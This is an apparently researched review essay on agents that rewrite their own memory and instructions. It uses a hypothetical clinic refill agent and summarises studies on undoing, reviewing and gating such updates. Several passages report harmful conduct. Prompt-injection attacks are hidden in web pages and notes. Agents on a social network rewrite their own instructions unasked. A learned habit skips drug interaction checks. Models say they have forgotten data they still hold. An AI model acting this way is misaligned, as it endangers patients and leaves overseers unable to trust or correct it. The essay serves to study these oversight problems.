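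Self-training also improved performance in an agent that learned to use a computer by practising. Its success rate in a code editor rose from 13% to 41%, but its rate of unsafe actions on a separate test rose from 40% to 55%. A clinic could reasonably want the improvement from either method, but would have to ask whether it can avoid the accompanying harm.

In one encouraging result, telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material reduced successful attacks by about a third, and the agent still solved 60% of the ordinary tasks. A similar instruction might let the clinic keep a note useful while limiting its authority. This kind of reminder was much less dependable in the Shanghai tests. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service, and two other models became less safe in sales.

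### Agents on a social network

Nearly all these experiments use simulated users and tasks. For their risk report, Liu and colleagues also ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a real social network where AI agents post and comment. Each agent can edit its SOUL file, which holds its basic instructions. The researchers used four open models and wrote starting SOUL files with low, medium or high caution.

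Some agents rewrote their own instructions in response to what they read, without being asked. Agents running on MiniMax-M2.1 were especially active, while weaker models read the posts and changed little. A cautious starting file made edits much less likely. The agents also stored what they had learned in logs, skill files and Python code, so monitoring only the SOUL file would have missed part of the change.

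Fewer attacks on the agents succeeded after the edits. The researchers gave all four models a SOUL file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B. The likely reason is that Moltbook's users often discussed security. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 concerned safety, and the agents seem to have become somewhat more suspicious as a result.

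An agent's own edits can therefore make it safer, and a clinic that blocked every change would lose those improvements. But the test covered only one rewritten file and one kind of attack, and the agents weren't doing real work for anyone. On a network where popular posts praised speed and obedience, the agents could have rewritten their instructions just as willingly and become less safe.

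## Whether a reviewer can see and undo the change

If an agent's notes have made it less safe, it may still be easy to fix, because someone can open the notes and delete the bad ones. This is the main practical reason to think memory is safer than weights. This holds only if a reviewer can read an entry, predict what it will lead the agent to do, and restore the agent's earlier behaviour if the prediction was wrong. A clinic, for example, could easily have staff who can read the entries but can't predict their effects or restore the earlier behaviour.

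### Reading a note and predicting its effect

Anyone at the clinic can read the heuristic about skipping interaction checks and see that it is dangerous. Many notes are harder to judge. An agent following the note "Clinicians prefer short messages" might leave out a warning, even though the note sounds harmless.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, measured the effects of 2,785 notes that an agent had written about its own decisions in simulated household tasks. They replayed each decision with and without the note and compared how likely the model was to choose each type of action. Most notes made almost no difference. Some of the others made the agent less likely to repeat the good decision they described, or more likely to repeat the mistake. The researchers compared only the first word or so of each action, so they would have missed a note's effect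 if it changed only which cupboard the agent opened. Still, the results show that a note that looks sensible can have a bad effect.

*Decision Context* (2026) reports that agents follow notes phrased as rules more consistently than notes that describe a past correction. "Approve repeat requests" may therefore change the refill agent's behavior more than "clinicians approved the last 40 repeat requests", although both could come from the same experience. A note's effect also depends on what else is in memory. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) studies cases where several relevant memories compete and the relationships among them change which one determines the agent's decision. A reviewer who sees only the new note can't foresee which memory that will be.

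Being able to read an agent's memory helps less with predicting its behavior than it first appears to, because the clinic usually has to run the agent with a note to find out what the note will do. It would test a change in the weights the same way.

### Putting back an old self-description

Tallam tested whether undoing a visible change also undoes its effects. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, had a self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a self-description with instructions to be concise, decisive and quick to act. In a training phase, users repeatedly asked for speed and few caveats, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to save. Tallam then restored the original self-description.

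The test consisted of five workplace decisions with information missing, such as whether to release a security patch when similar emergency releases had broken a customer's system. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7:

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
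| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit with memory | Decisive | Saved | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Saved | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit and the memory together raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points. After the reversal, it was still 3.4 points above the control. The share of the change that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

or about two thirds. A reviewer who checked only the self-description would have seen the original careful text and might have assumed that the agent was careful again.

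But Tallam left the memory in place. The reverted agent and the control differed only in their memory, so the behaviour must have come from the memory. This doesn't show that deleting the memory would have failed to remove it. The agent may have been doing what its users had asked it to remember. The experiment also had no agent that kept the careful self-description throughout and received the same requests for speed. If such an agent had also scored 5.4, the saved requests alone would explain the result, and the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect of its own.

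A condition that restores the self-description and also clears the memory would settle the matter. Tallam plans to add it, but points out that the result is largely known in advance. The model keeps nothing between calls, so after a complete reset it would receive the same input as the control, and any difference would come from randomness. Deleting everything works for an agent this simple. The result is less certain when a clinic deletes one note from an agent that has had months to copy it into summaries and scripts.

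Tallam ran a second experiment on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The memory held a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, and a program measured how far each response's meaning was from the control's. The share of the change that remained after the reversal averaged 0.78 and 0.80. But these memories were unrelated to the test tasks, so the extra text alone may have changed the responses, perhaps by encouraging short answers. Some of the distance could be ordinary variation between runs, because Tallam compared each control response only with itself.

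Tallam's planned follow-up includes a placebo: irrelevant text of the same length as the memory. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a similar placebo in a study of which news outlets models cite. Adding a memory about a houseplant produced no detectable change across six models, while memories with relevant content moved some measures about 35 points more than the houseplant memory did. This makes it more plausible that the content of the saved requests mattered in Tallam's first experiment, though the tasks were very different.

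### How consolidation hides where a rule came from

A clinic has to know which notes led to the behaviour to delete the right ones. Consolidation makes this harder. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. Each version looks like a reasonable summary of the previous one, and the final note doesn't show that the user ever said "mild".

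This example is invented, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found similar damage in experiments. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it repeatedly consolidate lessons from the correct solutions. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54% when it updated its memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it consolidated all the solutions together. The rewriting sometimes removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, or merged lessons from unrelated puzzles.

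The same experiences can therefore produce different rules depending on the order and grouping of the updates. Even if the clinic finds nothing wrong with any of the 400 notes, it still has to check the 12 rules.

Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, offers a way to measure what such an update does. Inhar defines interference as the expected divergence between an agent's policies before and after an update, on requests that it could already handle. A policy here means the probability that the agent gives to each possible action. In symbols,

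interference = E_q [ D(π_before(· | q), π_after(· | q)) ]

where q is a request, π is the policy, D measures how different two policies are, and E_q takes the average over requests. Suppose the refill agent used to issue 70% of repeat renewals itself and pass on the rest, and after consolidation it issues 95%. If D is the amount of probability that moves from one action to another, it is 0.25 for these requests. If they make up 40% of the agent's work and nothing else changes, the interference is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

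Inhar argues for keeping memory in separate modules, so that an update affects only requests that retrieve the updated module. If the agent opens a patient's file for one request in 500, a change to that file can alter at most one decision in 500, as long as it doesn't change what the agent retrieves for everyone else. A change to the 12 rules, which the agent reads every morning, can alter every decision. The clinic can use this difference to decide how widely to look for changes, but an update that affects few decisions isn't necessarily safe, since one missed drug interaction can kill someone.

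Lam and colleagues propose keeping a permanent log of what happened alongside the memory that the agent rewrites, and regularly correcting the memory against the log. If each nightly rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total could reach 365ε after a year without correction, but only about 7ε with weekly correction. This assumes that each correction removes nearly all the error, which Lam and colleagues don't test. A log that nobody can alter would also keep everything a patient had asked the clinic to delete.

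### Deleting a note and its copies

Ding and colleagues write that deleting an item from an agent's memory changes what the agent can retrieve but does not erase the item. Tests from 2026 mostly support this account.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) put an invented private code in an agent's memory, built a summary from the records, and deleted the original record. They compared this with a matched memory that never contained the code. When asked for the code, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced it in 136 of 200 cases after the deletion and in none of the 200 matched cases. This is not very surprising, because the summary copied the records word for word. But in another test, three models reassembled the code in 62% to 99% of cases even though memory held only its parts, in separate records, and a rule for joining them. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers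 also removed everything built from the deleted record, which they could do because their system tracked the sources of every summary.

Provenance records like these make deletion possible, but using them can take a lot of resources. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in long conversations and let a model write its own memories. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into those memories. They then built a system that encrypts each memory with a key derived from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message makes the message and all memories derived from it unreadable, even in backups. An attacker who held every file and the current keys recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with this system. Unencrypted copies that somebody made before the deletion stay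 readable.

The system also erases a memory when the deleted message was in the model's input but the model didn't use it, because the system can't detect which parts of the input the model used. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a memory written from an input of f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When users delete 1% of messages, a memory written from four messages survives 96% of the time, and one written from 100 survives 37% of the time. In the researchers' test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

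The clinic's consolidation job would do badly by this measure. If the agent reads all 400 notes before writing its 12 rules, deleting any one note erases all 12, and the clinic must rerun the job. In the researchers' tests, rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the agent's answers.

Without provenance, someone has to guess what else to delete. In *MemCut* (2026), a model chose ten messages to remove in addition to the one that disclosed a secret, but the secret could still be worked out from what remained in 39% to 76% of cases. Asking the agent to forget is no more reliable. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that models kept information even after replying that they had forgotten it.

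A secret is easier to look for than a habit because a tester can search for its exact words. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the work it cites on editable memory systems has not tested for influence that remains after deletion. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing habits in *MEMOREPAIR*, because the memories they studied include saved skills and procedures. They deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool that the agent relied on, and checked how six existing memory systems responded. The systems left 70% to 94% of the affected entries in use, and over 92% of later actions relied on information that was no longer valid.

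The researchers' own system withdraws everything derived from the source and puts back only what it can rebuild and check. If the provenance records are complete, no outdated entries stay in use. But after deletions in one set of tool-use tasks, the system restored only 22% of the entries it had classified as repairable. A clinic that removed a bad note this way could also lose useful scripts derived from it.

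### Restoring everything from a copy

A developer who has saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, can restore them exactly. To undo an add-on like the one in update 6, the developer only has to remove it. But nobody can tell what the agent has learned by reading the weights, so the clinic has to judge from the agent's behaviour whether it needs to undo the update.

Restoring a full copy of the memory store works as well as restoring a checkpoint, provided the clinic still has the same model and code. Both methods also remove anything useful the agent has learned since the copy. Clearing the memory completely is worse. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), removing all memory stopped it from misleading the agent, but the agent's use of people's preferences fell to 2%.

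Memory's advantage is that the clinic can remove one bad note and keep the rest, as long as it can trace the copies. The clinic could do something similar for update 6 by deleting the heuristic from the 400 notes and repeating the overnight training from the original weights, but only if it has kept the notes and knows which one to remove. Easily edited memory is also easier for outsiders to tamper with if they can reach the agent's files or the messages it reads.

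### After the agent has acted

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, studied what to do when an agent has already used a bad memory. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty record had changed the agent's answer. Each repair method received a list of the faulty records. The researchers checked whether the agent then answered correctly, and reran the successful cases with the repaired memory to see if the error returned. The last column combines the two results:

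| Repair | Correct after repair | Error returned in these cases | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Let a model judge which steps to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace what depended on the faulty record and redo only the steps that matter | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Trace the same way, but redo every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

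Deleting memories did poorly because the agent's earlier conclusions and plans still reflected the faulty record, and clearing everything also removed facts the agent needed. Wang and colleagues emphasise their tracing method's 85.3%, but the last column probably matters more for a clinic. Redoing every step was the best repair by that measure, though it took about 24 model calls per case instead of six. The tracing methods also need a detailed log of what each step relied on, and a clinic would first have to discover which record was faulty.

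None of these repairs changes the prescriptions the agent has already renewed. If the refill agent skipped interaction checks for three weeks, deleting the heuristic protects future patients, but the clinic would still have to find the patients who already have their medicine and check their prescriptions. If the clinic had logged which notes the agent read before each renewal, it could search the log for the heuristic and call the patients concerned. If the same habit had come from the overnight training in update 6, there would be no note to search for, and the clinic would have to recheck every renewal since that night.

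## Whether review can keep pace with the updates

Finding and undoing a bad note takes so much work that a clinic might prefer to catch it before the agent uses it. Whoever checks the notes would then have to keep up with the agent as it writes them.

### How many updates agents make

The available counts come mostly from experiments. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) counted the memories that agents saved while playing games. Each game left 23 to 255 memories in the store, and the agents wrote a median of 1.87 memories per decision in the games they won. Tayebati and colleagues studied agents that wrote fewer because they wrote rules only after something had gone wrong. Those agents proposed 2,306 rules in about 5,400 task attempts, or one for every 2.3 attempts.

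At those rates, an agent would produce 200 updates after about 107 decisions or 470 tasks. A busy clinic's agent could plausibly reach that in a day, although it may learn less from refills, which are more repetitive than games.

Personal assistants seem to save much less. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, about 26 each. That is an accumulated total, so it doesn't give a daily rate. But assistants have a very large number of users. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates that more than a billion people use AI. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they use ChatGPT. Neither figure shows how many users have memory turned on.

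If 100 million people had 26 entries each, a company that spent ten seconds reviewing each of the 2.6 billion entries would need about 4,000 full-time staff for a year. Each user, however, could read her own entries in under five minutes. Review is harder for an agent like the clinic's, which writes notes on behalf of many people who will never read them.

Human attention, not computing time, limits how many updates can be reviewed. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that checks each write against a policy and records it in an encrypted journal, and reports a median of 11 milliseconds per write. At that speed, 200 updates a day would take about two seconds.

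A clinic could save some of that attention by reviewing a note only when the agent is about to use it. In the game experiments, the memory system automatically showed the agents only 19% of their memories, though the agents could look up others. But reviewing a note just before it is used would interrupt a live request, and a patient might have to wait.

### When agents agree because they copied

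Several agents that share a memory may report the same lesson, which makes it look well supported. But they may all have copied one outdated note. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, designed a gate called GovMem to deal with this. It works in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations into one candidate memory and keeps a record of where each came from.
2. It estimates how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event don't count as separate votes.
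3. It looks for evidence against the claim and checks which situations the claim covers.
4. It saves the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person.

The second step could also catch the refill agent's heuristic. The approvals behind the heuristic all depended on the interaction check, so they weren't independent evidence for skipping that check.

The researchers tested GovMem on 120 candidate memories from their own project. People had labelled each candidate as safe to save automatically or not. The researchers used three main measures. False promotion is the share of automatically saved candidates that people had not labelled as safe. Review burden is the share of all candidates that the gate sends to a person. Direct recall is the share of safe candidates that the gate saves automatically.

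They compared GovMem with several other gates. One counts distinct sources and checks that the claim fits the situation. Another asks GPT-5.5 to judge the evidence. A third sends a person every candidate whose support isn't independent and applies the source-and-scope check to the rest. The last three columns apply the results to a clinic with 200 candidate updates a day, assuming five minutes per review:

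| Gate | False promotion | Review burden | Direct recall | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Bad notes saved automatically a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and scope | 0.371 | 0.042 | 0.985 | 8 | 0.7 | 65 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.097 | 0.375 | 0.970 | 75 | 6.3 | 12 |
| Review all non-independent | 0.033 | 0.492 | 0.881 | 98 | 8.2 | 3 |
| GovMem | 0.032 | 0.692 | 0.448 | 138 | 11.5 | 2 |

GovMem's burden of 0.692 means about 138 reviews (200 × 0.692), which would take one person 11.5 hours. The simpler third gate is nearly as safe and needs 40 fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that GovMem's advantage may be its more detailed records of evidence and scope. The simpler gate looks better for a clinic that only wants to keep bad notes out.

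These figures are uncertain. The researchers set aside 35 of the 120 candidates while developing the gate. On those 35, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111, against 0.400 for the source-and-scope gate. GovMem made only one mistake in the whole test, so 0.111 must mean that one of the nine notes it saved was bad. The researchers' interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 0.375.

The review burden also depends heavily on the data. On artificial examples built to contain copied and outdated claims, GovMem sent only 15.1% of candidates to a person. A clinic that planned its staffing on that figure would expect 30 reviews a day and might get 138.

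GovMem did much worse on notes from outside coding agents. The researchers selected 133 high-impact candidates, including 72 that an earlier version of the policy would have saved and 11 that had passed an extra verification step. Human reviewers rejected 114, said the other 19 needed more review, and found none safe to save automatically. The rejected notes included all 11 that had passed the extra step. What had counted as verification was usually routine output from a testing program, a list of files or the agent's own account of what it was doing.

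The result shows that an automatic gate can treat something that looks like a test as a passed test. It doesn't show that coding agents never write useful notes, since the researchers chose these candidates partly because they looked suspicious. Human reviewers also found the task difficult, and two of them gave the same label to only 78 of the 133 candidates (59%) before resolving their differences. Most disagreements were over whether to reject a note or investigate it further.

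### How carefully people approve requests

The time estimates assume that a reviewer checks the 138th note as carefully as the first. Anthropic has studied a similar problem in Claude Code, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

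According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

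An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, 5% is a very low refusal rate for commands meant to be obviously dangerous. A bad memory may be harder to spot than a command to delete a database, since a memory like "clinicians prefer short messages" looks harmless.

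This matters for GovMem because the table's last column leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. About 77 of the clinic's 138 daily reviews would be of notes that people had not labelled as safe. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of them, about 66 would get through, roughly as many as the source-and-scope gate saves by itself. The real number would probably be lower, because some of these notes would turn out to be acceptable and a reviewer who rejects many notes is likely to stay more alert than a tester who meets one dangerous command. But a gate that leaves most of its decisions to a tired reviewer may be much less safe than its false promotion rate suggests.

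People seem to be more careful with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A clinic might therefore get better reviews by showing its staff a few proposed changes to how the agent works than by showing them every note. Somebody would still have to check that these summaries hadn't left out the important conditions.

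### Replaying old cases

Another way to reduce the work is to test notes automatically. The gate that Tayebati and colleagues built replays old cases to do this, but most of the rules did not go through this test.

Of the 2,306 proposed rules, the program kept 1,244. It decided only about 800 of the proposals by replay and tried out the rest in the agent's next few sessions. The session trial does not check whether a rule harms tasks that used to go well, yet about two thirds of the kept rules had passed only this trial. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, replay would have required rebuilding the whole working environment for each test, and the program kept all 70 rules proposed there.

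The agents scored higher with the whole system than without it in all 16 comparisons, across four models and four sets of tasks, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the largest test, the average task-completion score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers didn't isolate the value of the gate by testing agents that save every rule immediately, so the improvement could have come mostly from having rules at all.

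Testing was cheap but slow. The system raised total spending from $177 to $304, which comes to about 6 cents for each proposed rule. It also made tasks take 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waited for an evaluation after every turn. A clinic could avoid some of the delay by testing new rules overnight.

The automatic scores can also be wrong. During development, the models that scored the agents' work penalised them for using the system's own diagnostic tools. In a sample of the models' explanations, 14% blamed those tools, and new instructions reduced this to 0.17%. A clinic would need to check its scoring program in the same way before trusting it to approve notes.

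### Trying to prove a lesson wrong

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats each lesson as a hypothesis that the agent should try to disprove. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and which program can check that result. It then tries the lesson temporarily on 40 cases: 8 where the lesson should help, 16 chosen to expose mistakes and 16 that the agent can already solve.

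The system commits a lesson to memory if it passes three tests. The average score on the first 8 cases must rise by at least 0.03, no more than 5% of the 16 difficult cases may fail, and the average loss on the last 16 must be at most 0.01. If a useful lesson fails because it is too broad, the system narrows the conditions under which it applies and tests it once more. If the lesson still fails, the system rejects it.

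One agent learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned "reschedule". The lesson helped with similar tasks but failed 3 of 16 difficult cases, such as requests to create a second event. The system then restricted the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matched. The narrower lesson passed all 16 cases, but its average benefit fell from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The system rejected another lesson outright. Under that lesson, the agent would follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request, which sometimes helped but left it open to attack.

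In one run, the system committed 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected another 101 that met the improvement requirement, and these failed an average of 23% of the difficult cases.

Across the main experiments, 3.6% of the committed lessons later made the agent worse on new cases. The rate rose to 10.6% without the difficult cases, and to 9.4% when another language model, rather than a checking program, judged the results. Saving lessons as ordinary sentences, without separate conditions and expected results, raised it to 11.3%. A system called ACE, which continually revises a written playbook, had a rate of 7.9% with the same underlying model. In a separate breakdown by task, harmful updates ranged from about 2% in school mathematics to 13% on a test of long conversations, so the low average may not carry over to a clinic.

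The method works best when a program can check whether the agent succeeded. The clinic can write a program to confirm that every renewal had an interaction check, but it would be much harder to write one that detects when a message left out a side effect it should have mentioned.

Sixteen difficult cases are also too few to show with confidence that a lesson meets the 5% limit. One failure is 6.25% of 16, so a lesson must pass all 16, but a lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases still has a 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, chance of doing so. To show with 95% confidence that a lesson fails less than 5% of the time, the clinic would need at least 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of their gate that allows for this uncertainty, but the gate in their main experiments used only the observed failure rate.

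Testing one lesson on 40 cases, with and without the lesson, takes 80 runs. For 200 lessons a day, that is 16,000 runs, far more than the refill requests the clinic is likely to receive. A computer can do the runs, but the clinic would have to pay for them and supply enough realistic cases.

### Letting experts start the process

A clinic could also have its experts propose the rules. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system in which an expert reviews a case and explains in ordinary language what the agent should have done. A model turns the explanation into a rule. The system checks the rule's format, confirms that it applies to the original case, and looks for other cases where it would apply by mistake. If it finds any, the model narrows the rule, for up to three rounds. If the problem remains, the system warns the expert.

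No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. Before saving a rule, the system checks it for conflicts with existing rules and backs up the whole collection. It also records who approved the rule and which case led to it. The rules sit outside the agent and correct its output afterwards, so the clinic could switch one off without changing the agent's memory.

This arrangement keeps the number of reviews manageable because people decide when to create a rule. An expert who has just spent ten minutes on a case is likely to read the proposed rule more carefully than someone working through a queue of 138. But the clinic learns only from mistakes an expert notices. If the agent also kept its own memory, the clinic would still need a gate for that memory.

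Omran and colleagues built a working version for processing invoices but report no figures on how many errors it prevented. Their system doesn't yet have review queues or track how well each rule performs. A clinic could usefully copy the design, but there is no evidence that it works better than the automatic gates.

### How small losses add up

Most automatic gates have to allow a small drop in score, because an agent's scores vary from run to run and a gate with no tolerance would reject many good updates. As with the patient monitor, these drops can add up if the gate compares each update with the version before it instead of with a fixed baseline. With a limit of ε per update, *n* updates may lower the score by as much as *n*ε.

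Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In one simulation, a company repeatedly updated a diagnostic program. An update could pass if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and lowered the other by no more than 5 points.

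Each simulated update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that got worse alternated. Suppose both start at 90%. After the first update, sensitivity is 87.5% and specificity is 91.25%. After the second, both are 88.75%. Each update improved one measure and stayed well within the limit, but together they lowered both. After 20 such updates, both would be down to 77.5%. This kind of decline occurred consistently when the researchers compared each version only with the last approved one.

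Memory gates can have the same weakness in less obvious forms. Tang and colleagues protect cases that the current agent can solve. If one lesson breaks a case, that case may no longer count as solved, and later lessons can make it worse without failing the test. The replay gate avoids this by comparing each case's new score with the score it had when it was first stored. But it replays at most two past successes for each rule, so losses can build up in tasks it doesn't replay.

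This may have happened to one of the agents that Tayebati and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Luna began 0.017 points ahead of the same model without rules on a set of app tasks and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate or its substitute trial. A further test of all the rules together didn't prevent the decline, because it was set to detect drops of at least 0.05 on stored cases and this loss was small and spread across many tasks. Conflicting rules or too much text could have caused the decline. Three of the five agents the researchers tracked improved over time, so a growing set of rules doesn't always cause harm.

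Tang and colleagues also found that their agent did best with about 120 to 150 saved lessons, and that an agent that saved everything got worse as its memory grew. If the clinic's gate accepted lessons at the rate in their experiment, 104 out of 380, the clinic's agent would save about 55 a day and pass 150 on the third day. The clinic would need a way to retire old lessons as well as a gate for new ones.

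More updates also give bad ones more chances to pass by luck. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of bad updates, 100 bad updates will produce about five mistakes. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period and divide that limit among the tests. They also require each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. In their simulations, this controlled the decline without blocking many useful updates.

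A limit of 0.2 bad approvals a day would allow the clinic an average of one every five days. With 200 candidate lessons a day, each test could have at most a 0.001 chance of accepting a bad lesson. If a bad lesson is one that fails at least 5% of difficult cases, the clinic would have to test each lesson on 135 cases without a failure before accepting it. With only 10 candidates a day, 77 cases each would be enough. The clinic would then run 770 difficult cases a day instead of 27,000, so limiting how often the agent may propose a lesson could do more to make review practical than speeding up the tests.

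## What adaptive medical devices show

A clinic that can't review every note might instead approve a range of changes in advance. The FDA has let device companies do this for several years through change plans. It also oversees insulin pumps that adjust themselves to each patient, hospital pumps that follow rules the hospital writes, and genetic tests that rely on growing databases. In each case, someone had to decide who checks a change made after approval.

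### How many devices have a change plan

Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress expressly allowed them.

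A company that never expects to retrain its model has no use for a plan, and writing one means designing tests for changes that may never happen. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained authorisation for plans. They call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" and think some barriers remain unidentified.

The study counted plans, not the changes that companies made under them, so the low figure doesn't show that plans work badly. Judging the plans would require knowing how many updates went out under them and how many caused trouble. But the figure should make a clinic cautious about relying on such plans, because device companies know much better than an agent's developer what they will want to change, and few have planned it in advance.

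It can also be hard for outsiders to learn what a plan permits. Only 72% of the 43 plans reported all four things the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among plans with a notification method, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on messages in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes, and over half used more than one method. A new label may be enough for a device that changes once a year. But clinicians who received a message about each of an agent's 20 new notes a day would probably stop reading the messages, so a clinic would do better to announce only changes to rules that affect many patients.

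### Is any device "self-updating"?

Reports in August 2026 described GE HealthCare's MIM Contour as "self-updating". The software outlines organs on CT and MR scans to help clinicians plan radiation therapy. If it retrained itself and deployed the new model, it would very closely parallel an agent that saves its own rules.

The reports seem to have combined two separate features. According to AuntMinnie's *GEHC nets FDA clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0*, the software starts outlining automatically, with little action from the user. The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for future model updates, including updates that cover more parts of the body. GE HealthCare (2026) announced a new brain model and a revised male pelvis model in a new version. So the software outlines each scan automatically, but the company still appears to build and release the models.

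No authorised device seems to retrain its own model and start using the result without anyone releasing it, although this is hard to confirm because the public descriptions of some plans are incomplete. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic updates therefore remains mostly untested.

Devices that use language models are also rare. MedTech Dive reported after the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions a generative AI device, made by UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both could be right, because a company can have clearance before it has a product on sale. Innolitics, a consultancy, describes UpDoc's device as a conversation on the outside with a deterministic protocol on the inside, under a clinician's supervision. The model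 can vary its wording, but fixed rules limit what happens next, much like the refill agent with added code that refuses any renewal without an interaction check.

### Insulin pumps that adjust to each patient

Some insulin pumps change their own settings without anyone's approval. Insulet's Omnipod 5, which the FDA cleared in 2022, adjusts insulin delivery every five minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. When the wearer fits a new pump, about every three days, the system also recalculates its baseline rate from how much insulin the wearer has recently needed. If the sensor readings stop, it falls back to a cautious rate.

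Beta Bionics' iLet, cleared in 2023, goes further. To set it up, the user enters only a body weight, and the system works out the insulin doses. The user then reports whether each meal is usual for them, larger or smaller, and the system learns how much insulin to give for it.

The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested this system in a 2022 trial that assigned 219 people with type 1 diabetes to the iLet and 107 to their usual care. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over roughly the past three months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe episodes of low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. Those rates reflect only about ten episodes and three episodes, too few to tell whether the device made them more common. The trial is good evidence that a device can adapt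 to each person and help on average, but much weaker evidence about rare harms, which are the main worry with the refill agent.

The FDA didn't need to review each patient's new settings because it had reviewed the procedure that calculates them. The system can change certain numbers but can't stop using the glucose sensor. Its mistakes also tend to show up in the sensor's readings within hours.

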